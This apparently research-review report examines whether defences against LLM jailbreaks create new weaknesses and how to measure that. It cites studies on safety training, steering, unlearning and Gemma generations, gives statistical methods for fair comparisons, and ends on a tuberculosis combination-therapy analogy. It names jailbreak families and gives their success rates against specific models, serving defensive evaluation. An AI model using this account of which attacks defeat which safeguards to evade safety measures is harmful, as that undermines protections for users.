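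Since then, researchers have built defences specifically for conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes several. Some train models on examples of many-turn attacks, or on pairs of better and worse responses to them. Others train a model against an attacker that improves along with it, or use several AI agents to detect and mislead an attacker. According to the paper, these defences can still overlook risk that builds up early in a conversation, or respond so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

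These newer defences help a good deal. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested two of them against its own set of many-turn attacks, allowing one attempt per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first defence cut the attacks' success rate from 62% to 18%, and the second cut it to 24%. The second also cut the rate on GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, from 71% to 19%. An attacker with more attempts would probably succeed more often.

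This progress came from defending against many-turn attacks directly, so it is not evidence that defences against other kinds of jailbreak also protect against many-turn ones. The same is true of Anthropic's switch to a classifier that evaluates the whole conversation.

### Larger models and models that reason about rules

Large classifiers did better than small ones when Howe and colleagues moved the attack string a short distance, but size alone does not make a model hard to jailbreak. Xu and colleagues attacked ten models that had no added defences. Qwen3-235B and Mistral 7B had almost the same average attack success rate, about 62%, although Qwen3-235B has more than 30 times as many parameters.

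Training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers seems more promising, because a rule against giving harmful help applies whatever form the request takes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained this way, had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 17%. On the HarmBench requests, the machine-optimised attack and reversed text never worked, and a cipher worked 0.5% of the time. But many-turn conversation still succeeded 53% of the time, and wrapping the request in another task succeeded 68.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that human testing and several layers of safety training also made newer models more robust, but comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

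Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both from 2026, resist fixed text disguises much better than attacks built on feedback or persuasion. Chu and colleagues found a similar gap when they added filters to older models. The filters easily stopped variations on a known text but were less effective against prompts that a second model wrote afresh for each request.

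## Have defences been shown to make models weaker elsewhere?

At least one defence has been shown to make a model weaker elsewhere. Safety training made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, harder to jailbreak with requests refined by a second model, but it nearly doubled the success rate of machine-optimised strings. Most of the other evidence is less direct. Showing this clearly requires comparing the same model with and without a defence and finding that the defence created a weakness. The closest studies meet these conditions to different degrees.

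| What changed | Same model before and after? | Was the change a defence? | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training of Qwen3-4B | Yes | Yes | Resistance to machine-optimised strings |
| Steering (adjusting a model's activations as it runs) to reduce over-refusal | Yes | No, it loosened one | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| New generations of Google's Gemma models | No | Only in part | Resistance on some subjects, in one generation |
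| Unlearning (training a model to lose dangerous knowledge) | Yes | Yes | Answers to some harmless questions |
| Defences for safety, fairness or privacy | Yes | Yes | Often one of the other two |

### Safety training with opposite effects

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had gone through further reinforcement learning for safety, a kind of training that rewards good answers. They allowed up to ten attempts on each harmful request and repeated every attack with ten random seeds. These are the attack success rates on two standard sets of requests, which partly overlap:

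| Attack | HarmBench, before and after | JailbreakBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised strings | 36% → 67% | 28% → 63% |
| Requests refined by a second model | 98% → 75% | 96% → 74% |
| Templates | 86% → 83% | 83% → 84% |

The success rate of machine-optimised strings rose by 31 and 35 percentage points, far more than it varied between repeats. The second version was trained from the first, so the safety training probably caused the rise. But the training was run only once, so it's unclear whether repeating it would have the same effect.

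Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, and machine-optimised strings often look nothing like these. This could explain why the training did not help against the strings, but it is still unknown why they became almost twice as successful.

The absolute figures are probably too high. A small language model judged the answers, and one of the paper's examples of a successful attack on another model is a harmless guide to sharing open-source software. The same judge scored both versions of Qwen3-4B, so its mistakes would distort the comparison only if safety training changed how often the model gives the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong.

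The new weakness may matter less than it seems, because the strings take more computation than some other attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimated how much computation each attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. On the original model, the strings never reached that rate within ten attempts. After safety training, they reached it with an average of 189 trillion calculations per HarmBench request, compared with 45 trillion for requests refined by a second model and 25 trillion for templates. Optimising the strings also requires access to the parameters of the model or a similar one.

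An attacker who could use any of the three attacks would therefore have little reason to choose the strings. The safety training helped against that attacker, because it lowered the success rate of the best attack from 98% to 83% on HarmBench and from 96% to 84% on JailbreakBench.

The effect also varied by subject. On HarmBench requests about cybercrime or other illegal activities, templates got more harmful answers per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data cover some subjects much better than others.

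They also tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. On HarmBench, all three attacks always worked on the model before it had any training as an assistant. The later stages had these attack success rates:

| After this stage | Machine-optimised strings | Requests refined by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
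| Preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The last two stages undid much of the protection the first had provided. All three attacks became more successful, so there was no trade-off between jailbreak families. The stages also did not create a weakness in the strict sense, because no success rate rose above the original 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included too few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers can make careful refusal a lower priority.

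Meade and colleagues found preference-optimised models much harder to attack, but they compared models from different developers. In Tulu 3, where the same model goes through successive training stages, preference optimisation made the model easier to attack.

### When steering loosens a defence

Developers can reduce over-refusal without retraining a model by steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for this on four small open models. To preserve proper refusals, they calculated the vectors from examples that included harmful requests paired with refusals.

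Most of the steering methods made the models answer more of the harmless requests that sound harmful, while still refusing plain harmful requests about as often as before. On Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score for plain harmful requests was 97% without steering and between 87% and 98% with it, depending on the method. But when the researchers put jailbreak prompts in front of the same kind of request, the score was 55% without steering and only 25% to 36% with it. Steering reduced safety under jailbreaks in all 20 combinations of a model and a method, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

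Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason when they plotted one model's activations. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that pushes the model towards answering harmless requests will tend to push it towards answering jailbreaks too. The methods that did most to reduce over-refusal often lost the most resistance to jailbreaks.

Steering can make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks even when its purpose has nothing to do with refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to make two vectors, one to increase compliance and another to make models answer in the JSON data format. An attack in which a second model combines several persuasion techniques succeeded against Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. The compliance vector also increased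 the share of plain harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 2% to 38.5%.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word choices most at the very start of an answer, where a model usually begins to refuse or comply. Once it begins to comply, it tends to continue. They reduced the effect by including harmful prompts when they calculated the vector. Goyal and Daumé took a similar precaution and still saw jailbreaks succeed more often, so this is probably only a partial solution.

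*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering for a range of behaviours usually changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With template jailbreaks, steering for some behaviours raised the success rate by more than 30%. Success rates changed more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, even though the larger models were safer before steering.

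The steering clearly caused the changes, because the researchers compared each model with steering on and off. Steering is not itself a defence, but it matters here because a developer who uses it to reduce the over-refusal that a defence causes may lose some of the protection. Neither Goyal and Daumé nor Xiong and colleagues measured whether steering left a model easier to jailbreak than it was before any safety training, so their results show lost protection rather than a new weakness.

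*Steering Awareness* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when someone is steering its activations, which could be useful for defence. Without steering, the trained model complied with 23% of plain harmful requests, up from 1% before the training. Under strong steering towards harmful compliance, it complied with 49%, compared with 13% for the original model. The new training probably undid some of the model's earlier safety training, although the researchers had mixed in ordinary instructions to prevent this. The test used direct requests and steering, not jailbreak prompts, so it provides little evidence on whether the training helped one family of jailbreaks more than another.

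### A less robust generation of Gemma

Developers also change their defences when they release a new model, and the new model is not always harder to jailbreak. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search tried combinations of strategies, text disguises and harmful subjects, and kept the best attack for each combination. The table shows the share of these attacks that got a harmful answer.

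| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 21% | 19% | 34% | 12% |
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to jailbreak in every repeat of the search, though Mitra does not claim statistical significance because there were only three repeats per model. It also gave harmful answers to plain requests most often, at 11% compared with about 5% for each of the others. Gemma 4 was the most robust overall, but complied with misinformation requests far more often than Gemma 1.

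It is unclear whether a defence caused any of this. The models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and their training data and methods changed too. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests this disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best. The search may also have more ways to succeed against a more capable model.

Attacks that the search found on one generation rarely got harmful answers from another, with success rates between 1.4% and 7.9%. The search adapts its attacks to the model it targets, so many of them would probably fail on any other model. The low success rates therefore don't show that each release fixed old weaknesses and introduced new ones.

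The study also breaks down its results by harmful subject rather than by jailbreak family. It is good evidence that robustness can fall from one release to the next, and that a model can improve on average while becoming worse on a particular subject. It can't show whether a patch against one jailbreak made another succeed.

### Unlearning and harmless questions

If unlearning removed all of a model's dangerous knowledge, a jailbreak would have nothing to extract. One common method, RMU, trains the model to produce random activations on text about the dangerous subject while keeping its activations on other text unchanged.

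*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of unlearning makes models fragile. A model may answer a harmless question badly if it contains a single word from the "forgotten" material. The paper compares the word to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model. During unlearning, the model learns to connect individual words with the random activations, and it makes the same connection when those words appear in a harmless question.

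Here unlearning itself causes the problem, but it affects ordinary users and doesn't make any jailbreak easier, so it is more like over-refusal than a new weakness. Dang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding small random changes to the model's activations on ordinary questions during training. This made the model less sensitive to the forgotten words without restoring the dangerous knowledge.

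The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples after RMU can restore most of its dangerous abilities. The model had those abilities before the defence, so this is a remaining gap, although people sometimes describe it as a new weakness. The survey also describes a way to make unlearning harder to reverse through small parameter changes, and reports that the same approach can improve resistance to jailbreaks.

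### When a defence against one risk increases another

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest search for side effects, comparing 14 defended models with their undefended versions. The models covered 12 defence methods, each meant to improve safety, fairness or privacy. The researchers used nine measures, three for each aim, including compliance with harmful requests, agreement with stereotypes and leakage of private data. For each measure, they calculated the change in risk as a percentage of the undefended model's risk.

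They ran every test five times. If a risk that the defence did not target rose by a statistically significant amount, they called the result a conflict. They called a significant fall a synergy, and anything else neutral. Their tables contain 84 such results, of which 53 are conflicts, 10 are synergies and 21 are neutral. The count includes very small effects, since even a change of 0.5% could be significant under this rule.

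Five of the models had defences meant to improve safety. The table shows how often these models gave out real email addresses from their training data, and how often they failed to refuse direct requests for private information.

| Original model and defence | Change in leaked addresses | Change in failures to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, with training on human feedback about safety | +3% | −83% |
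| Vicuna, with Safe Unlearning | +10% | −7% |
| Mistral 7B, with Safe Unlearning | +52% | +6% |
| Zephyr, with RMU | +27% | −37% |
| Llama 2 7B, with preference optimisation | +2% (not significant) | +32% (not significant) |

Leakage rose significantly in four of the five models. Three of those four also refused more of the direct requests, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that privacy had improved.

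The fairness defences had larger effects on harmful requests. Meng and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 that had been edited with DAMA, a method that changes a model's parameters to reduce gender stereotypes. Failures to refuse harmful requests rose by 72% in the smaller model and 62% in the larger one. Both models also refused more harmless requests, so the edits had not simply made them more willing to answer. Two Mistral models retrained for fairness showed the same pattern, but their failures to refuse harmful requests rose less, by 9% and 13%.

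These percentages are hard to interpret because they are relative. A rise from 5% to 8.6% and a rise from 50% to 86% would both appear as +72%. The measure also counts any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. In Mitra's tests of Gemma, counting answers this way made attacks look two to three times as successful as they were.

When defending against one risk made another worse, the reverse was not necessarily true. In a separate experiment on two small models, fairness defences made privacy worse, but privacy defences did little harm to fairness and sometimes improved it.

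To explain the conflicts, Meng and colleagues looked for neurons, the individual units inside a network, that affect two risks at once. They raised each neuron's activation in 20 steps from zero to its usual level and measured how this changed the probability of a risky answer. They then listed about the top 0.1% of neurons for each kind of risk. They called a neuron "conflict-entangled" if it was on two of these lists and made one risk more likely but the other less likely. In one version of Mistral 7B, about 458 neurons were on the fairness list. Of these, 26 had opposite effects on fairness and privacy, and 19 on fairness and safety.

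Suppose one of these neurons makes stereotyped answers less likely but leaks more likely. A fairness defence that makes the neuron more active would then also increase leaks. If this explains the side effects, the activity of such neurons should change in the direction that matches the measured change in risk. It did so for both privacy and fairness in four of the five models with safety defences.

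This agreement is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to apply the same defence while leaving those neurons unchanged and check whether the side effect disappears. Meng and colleagues propose training that avoids these neurons, but only as an idea for future defences.

Meng and colleagues compare kinds of risk, not jailbreak families. Their results show that defences can have harmful side effects inside a model, and suggest how these effects might arise. They do not show, for example, that a defence against disguised text makes many-turn jailbreaks more successful. Two jailbreak families might depend on the same neurons in opposite ways, but no one has yet looked for such neurons.

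### How common are created weaknesses?

Many defences improve resistance to attacks that they did not target. According to Meng and colleagues, Safe Unlearning makes a model much harder to jailbreak by training it on a small set of plain harmful questions, with no jailbreaks included. Yet the Mistral model with this defence had the largest rise in leaked addresses of the five. A defence can therefore protect against jailbreaks it was not trained on and still increase another risk.

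When Reš and colleagues tested their own defence under 23 attack conditions, the median harmfulness score fell in 21 of them. For a cipher attack it fell from 9 to 2 on a ten-point scale, while one machine-optimised attack still had a median of 8. The defence is therefore unlikely to have created a large new weakness in those 21 conditions, at least for attackers who do not know about it, though harmfulness could still have risen for some requests. Xu and colleagues found no attack that became more successful, though their tests may have recorded small rises as zero.

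In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, safety and robustness. Models that scored well in one category tended to score well in the others. This does not rule out trade-offs within a model. A developer who invests heavily in every category could achieve high scores throughout, even if some patches made another category slightly worse.

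In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) report that a model with defensive fine-tuning still failed 39.2% of the time against a different threat to AI agents, but this weakness may have existed before the fine-tuning.

The clearest rises in attack success have come from defences that change the model itself. These include the safety training of Qwen3-4B and two cases from the previous section, the lighter retraining of Llama 3.1 8B and the retraining of Qwen 2.5 7B on plain harmful requests. In all three cases other attacks became less successful, including, for the two Qwen models, the attack that had worked best before the training. Defences therefore seem to create new weaknesses less often than they protect against other attacks or leave existing gaps open, but retraining creates them often enough that developers should test for them.

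A more exact estimate is not possible, because few researchers test whether defences create new weaknesses. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found no tests of whether steering weakened a model's safety under jailbreaks. Meng and colleagues say that most studies of defences measure only the risk that the defence targets. Even a study that tests several attacks can miss a new weakness if it reports only their average success rate. For Qwen3-4B on HarmBench, the average success rate of the three attacks rose only from 73% to 75%, although the rate for one attack rose by 31 points and the rate for another fell by 23.

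There is even less evidence for leading commercial models. The studies that compare families of jailbreaks before and after adding a defence all use open models, most of them small, and outsiders can seldom test a commercial model without its safety training.

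## How can a new weakness be told from one that was already there?

To show that a patch created a weakness, a tester has to find that an attack succeeds more often after the patch than before, and rule out other explanations for the increase. Chance, extra attempts, errors by the judge or a change in over-refusal can make it look as if there is a new weakness when there isn't, or hide a real one.

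### What a fair comparison needs

A test that could settle the question would include:

- the same model with and without the patch, in the same set-up;
- the same harmful requests for both versions;
- every jailbreak family, including some that the developer left out when building the patch;
- several answers to each prompt;
- the same attack budget for both versions;
- both fixed prompts and attacks that adapt to the version they face.

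A tester who has only the patched model can find out which attacks work, but not whether they worked before the patch. Comparing two releases doesn't isolate the defence's effect, because developers usually change much more than one defence between them. The test set-up can also change the result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one machine-optimised attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable set-ups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The highest figure came from a different template for formatting the conversation, and the lowest from a compressed copy of the model.

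If a defence involves retraining the model, testing it needs two more controls. The developer can retrain the original model in the same way on harmless examples, to see whether any further training would have caused the rise in vulnerability. The developer can also repeat the real retraining to see whether the rise recurs. Meng and colleagues tested models that other researchers had already released, so each of their results comes from a single training run.

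A test for new weaknesses must include prompts that failed against the undefended model. If it includes only prompts that succeeded, the success rate starts at 100% and cannot rise, so the test can never reveal a weakness the defence created. It can also make a useless defence look effective. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak prompts each succeed half the time, and a researcher keeps the 500 or so that succeeded and reruns them with a useless patch. About 250 succeed, so the patch seems to have halved the success rate.

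The held-out attack families should work differently from those the patch targets. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained against one kind of machine-optimised string. It also resisted other attacks that aim for the same wording in its answer, but it remained vulnerable to requests refined by a second model. Testing an attack at only one setting can also miss a change at another. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that success rates vary substantially with choices such as the number of conversation rounds.

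Testers need several answers to each prompt because a patch can change how success is spread across requests without changing the average. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed against the original model and the other 80 never do, while every request succeeds 20% of the time against the patched model. With one answer per request, both models have a success rate of about 20%. With 50 answers per request, 20% of requests succeed at least once against the original model and almost 100% do against the patched one.

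Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw a milder version of this when they made two Llama 2 models choose their words more randomly. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% over most of the range of randomness, while the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose. Angell and colleagues therefore measured both the average and the highest score across ten answers.

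Both versions need the same attack budget because more attempts bring more successes. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that uses a fictional scenario. On Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack was 32 percentage points ahead when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the fictional-scenario attack could collect only one. It was 50 points behind when both could collect five, though its search method had also been changed.

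Testing the same prompts on each version of a model allows an exact comparison, but prompts tuned on the undefended model tend to do worse on any other version, which can hide a new weakness. Ehghaghi and colleagues could find the rise in Qwen3-4B because they ran the search for strings again on each version. Attacks designed around the defence are an even better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

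### A measure of the change

For bacteria, the effect size C is the logarithm of a ratio of two MICs. Success rates can't rise above 100%, so the closest counterpart uses the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. If a family's success rate is a before the patch and a′ after it, the change is

D = log₂ [ (a′ / (1 − a′)) / (a / (1 − a)) ]

A D of +1 means that the odds of success have doubled, as they do when the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 33% to 50%. A positive D means more vulnerability, whereas a positive C means more resistance. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on HarmBench, before and after its safety training:

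| Attack | Success rate | Change in points | Relative change | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised strings | 36% → 67% | +31 | +86% | +1.9 |
| Requests refined by a second model | 98% → 75% | −23 | −23% | −4.0 |
| Templates | 86% → 83% | −3 | −3% | −0.3 |

Relative change exaggerates changes from a small baseline and understates changes from a large one. It makes the rise for strings look almost four times as big as the fall for refined requests, even though refined requests now fail 25% of the time, up from 2%. D treats successes and failures alike, so it reflects this twelvefold increase in failures. It also distinguishes the two 72% rises compared earlier, with values of +0.8 for the rise from 5% to 8.6% and +2.6 for the rise from 50% to 86%.

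Testers should still report the two success rates alongside D. A rise from one success in 1,000 to four gives a D of +2, although attackers gain little. D is also undefined when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Testers commonly fix this by adding 0.5 to the number of successes and the number of failures in each test. With this correction, a change from no successes to one in 200 requests gives a D of +1.6, so D means little without a margin of error.

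### How many requests are enough?

Suppose that a patch raises a family's success rate from 10% to 15%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% "power"). If the tester uses different requests for the two versions, the number needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + a′(1 − a′)] / (a′ − a)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

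Testing more families requires more requests per version. Xu and colleagues tested 13. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 49%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 13, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.89 and the number of requests needed to about 1,210 per version. Niloy and Rahaman compared 21 pairs of models without a correction and found 14 significant differences. Chance alone would produce about one, so most of the 14 are probably real, but it's unclear which.

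Xu and colleagues tested 200 requests from HarmBench, as did Ehghaghi and colleagues. With 200 requests for each version, successes in this example rise from 20 to 30. That is a rise of about 1.5 standard errors, which the test would detect only about a third of the time. D is +0.7, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.5. Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests and that some studies use as few as 40.

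Small tests can still detect very large effects. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, used 40 runs for each condition, which gave it only a 21% chance of detecting a rise from 0% to 10%. But each defence it tested changed a model's success rate by either at most 2.5 percentage points or at least 97.5.

Using the same requests for both versions makes a test more sensitive, because some requests succeed more easily than others with or without the patch. Suppose that 16 of the 200 requests succeed both before and after the patch, four succeed only before and 14 only after. The totals are still 20 and 30. McNemar's test leaves out the 182 requests whose result did not change and gives the probability that 18 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to four, which is about 3%. If the same totals came from two unrelated sets of requests,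 the probability of a difference at least this large by chance would be about 13%.

If results changed in these proportions, a paired test would need about 280 requests for 80% power, compared with 680 for each version without pairing. The reduction depends on how closely the two versions' results agree. Pairing would not help if a request's result before the patch did not help predict its result after. Even the 3% result would not be statistically significant after a correction for 13 families. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, specifies a paired test with identical cases and settings and a correction for multiple comparisons.

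### Repeated runs are not extra requests

Running each prompt five times shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how the result would differ with other prompts. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, calculates its margins of error as if 1,000 prompts with five runs each were 5,000 independent trials. For a success rate of 15%, this gives a margin of ±1.0 percentage points. If every prompt gave the same result each time, the correct margin would be that of 1,000 trials, ±2.2 points. The true margin is between the two, and a tester can estimate it by resampling prompts, each with all its runs.

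Meng and colleagues judged each change against the variation between their five runs. For multiple-choice tests they turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so the runs would hardly have differed. A change of +0.95% in one multiple-choice test of bias therefore counted as significant, while a change of +33.6% in a test of toxic writing, which kept the randomness, did not. This comparison doesn't show whether either change would appear with other questions.

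The published margins of error for Qwen3-4B, one or two points, reflect only variation across the ten repeats. Accounting for the choice of 200 requests as well widens them to about seven points, but the 31-point rise is still more than six standard errors.

### Errors by the judge

An automated judge can make a patch look harmful by treating the two versions' answers differently. Suppose that the true success rate is α, and that the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. The measured rate will on average be

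measured ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. For the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. If the two systems were a model before and after a patch, the tester would report a new weakness that did not exist.

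A patch often changes how a model writes, which can easily change how often a judge errs. For instance, a judge that handles short refusals well might misread a long, sympathetic one. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that a judge gave more false alarms for models retrained with Circuit Breakers than for other models. They also ran two popular judges on 5.3 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The two judges' success rates differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

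Verdicts from different scoring methods sometimes differ even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and measured a success rate of 96% when they searched the answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored the content. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Using human graders instead of an automated judge can change a study's conclusion. In published results, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 as resisting about 88% of 313 jailbreak prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as resisting about 79% of the same prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human graders put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

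The remedy is for people to label a sample of answers from each version and each family, without knowing which version wrote them. The tester can then estimate t and f separately and correct the measured rate:

α = (measured ASR − f) / (t − f)

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this correction gives 50% for both systems. The correction is hardest to make for robust models, because they provide few real successes to check. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the methods behind FAR.AI's ranking, reports that its judge missed 21 of 85 real successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The samples for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so there was no way to estimate how often the judge would miss one.

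Extra attempts also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, about 60% of the requests that a model always refuses will count as jailbroken after 90 attempts.

### Measuring what an attack costs

Measuring the cost of an attack can reveal changes that don't show up in its success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one of which complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the success rate is 100% for both. *TRACE* (2026), which tests many-turn attacks, divides the average spending per request by the success rate to get the cost of one success. The ratio of this cost with a defence to the cost without it shows how much harder the attack has become.

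Suppose an attacker sends an average of ten messages per request and succeeds half the time, so each success takes an average of 20 messages. After a patch, the attacker sends 16 per request and succeeds a fifth of the time, so each success takes 80. The ratio of the new figure to the old is 4, or two doublings on the logarithmic scale used for the MIC. A ratio below 1 would mean that the attack took fewer messages per success after the patch, which could reveal a created weakness even if the success rate had not changed.

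For Qwen3-4B, the safety training looks less effective when measured by the computation an attack needs. The computation needed to reach a 50% success rate with refined requests rose only from 31 to 45 trillion calculations, about half a doubling, although D was −4.0. The measures differ because D reflects the hardest requests, which still fail after ten attempts, while the computation needed to reach 50% depends on the easier ones. For templates, the computation needed rose from 21 to 25 trillion calculations.

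Comparisons between families of jailbreaks depend on whether testers count attempts or tokens (short pieces of text), because one attempt can use far more tokens than another. On Llama 3 8B, Xu and colleagues found that a request framed as a coding task used about 900 tokens, while a machine-optimised attack used 444,000.

The average cost per jailbreak can also mislead. In an invented example, an attacker spends $900 finding one jailbreak and another $100 finding 99 minor variations of it. The average is $10, but anyone starting from nothing would have to spend about $900. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives less credit to successes that took more steps, but its single score does not by itself show whether a patch made successes rarer or slower.

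### Holding over-refusal constant

A patch may make every family of jailbreaks less successful by making the model more cautious about everything, or more successful by making it less cautious. To separate this effect from a change in resistance to one family, the developer has to compare versions of the model that refuse the same share of harmless requests.

Matching refusal rates before and after a patch is easy when a defence has an adjustable threshold, such as the score above which a filter blocks a request. When the patch is retraining, the developer can instead instruct the original model to be more cautious, and adjust the instruction until both versions refuse equally often. If a family of jailbreaks succeeds less often against the patched model than against this cautious version, the patch has done more than increase refusals. If the family succeeds more often against the patched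 model than against the original without the instruction, even though over-refusal has not fallen, greater permissiveness is unlikely to be the reason.

The requests labelled harmful in a test must also be ones that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten political questions in the collection that Chu and colleagues used, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A patch that made a model answer acceptable questions would improve the model but raise its measured attack success rate.

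Tests of over-refusal need large samples too. Of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, o1 handled about 232 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, but Beyer and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests are practical because each prompt needs only one answer.

### Has the model changed, or have the attackers?

After a patch, a developer may see more successful attacks of one kind in its usage logs. To find the cause, the developer can keep a private copy of the unpatched model and test both versions on attempts logged before and after the patch.

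In the invented example of patch A, attackers moved from machine-optimised strings to many-turn conversation, which the patch did not affect. A replay would give these numbers of successes:

| | Undefended model | Patched model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts from before the patch | 60 | 20 |
| 100 attempts from after the patch | 51 | 43 |

With the same attempts, the patch cuts successes from 60 to 20, so it did not make the model weaker overall. Successes on the patched model then rise from 20 to 43 because attackers changed what they tried. The bottom row shows that the patch now prevents eight of the 51 attacks that would succeed without it. These totals could hide a weakness the patch created, so the developer should also compare the two versions on each family of attacks.

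Replaying works less well for conversations, because an attacker chooses each message in response to the last answer. The developer would need a simulated attacker that can adapt its messages to each version's answers. Attempts made after the patch may also include prompts that attackers tuned to the patched model, which would make the unpatched model look safer than it is.

The developer could also release the patch to a random half of users and compare the two halves over the same period. At first, both halves should contain a similar mix of attackers. The comparison becomes less reliable as attackers notice the difference and move to accounts without the patch. This design also leaves half the users on a model with a known weakness. In either design, the developer needs to record failed attempts as well as successful ones to calculate a success rate.

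## Does stacking several defences help?

Stacking defences usually helps, but it helps less when the defences miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss the same tenth of attacks, using both is no better than using one, whereas two filters that each miss a tenth but have no missed attacks in common will together stop everything.

### Why tuberculosis needs several drugs

Streptomycin was the first antibiotic to work well against tuberculosis, but bacteria soon became resistant when doctors used it alone. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes a patient in whom about one bacterium in 89,000 resisted the drug at the start of treatment, and one in 367 five weeks later. In a British trial, streptomycin alone led to resistance in 70% of cases after 120 days. When doctors added a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, resistance appeared in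 at most 9%.

The combination works because bacteria that resist several drugs at once are rare. Kerantzas and Jacobs assume that, for each of three drugs, one bacterium in 10⁵ (100,000) is naturally resistant. If the mutations are unrelated, one in 10⁵ × 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁵ resists all three. A severe infection contains between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ bacteria. At the upper end, about 100,000 would resist any given drug before treatment began, about one would resist any given pair, and the chance that even one resisted all three would be about one in 100,000.

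This multiplication fails if a single change can defeat several drugs. Many bacteria can pick up a plasmid that carries several resistance genes. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* instead becomes resistant through its own mutations, and *Can We Prevent Antimicrobial Resistance by Using Antimicrobials Better?* gives this as one reason why combinations have worked so well against it. Doctors later used combinations against HIV, which copies itself so inaccurately that variants resistant to any one drug are common, but variants resistant to three are not.

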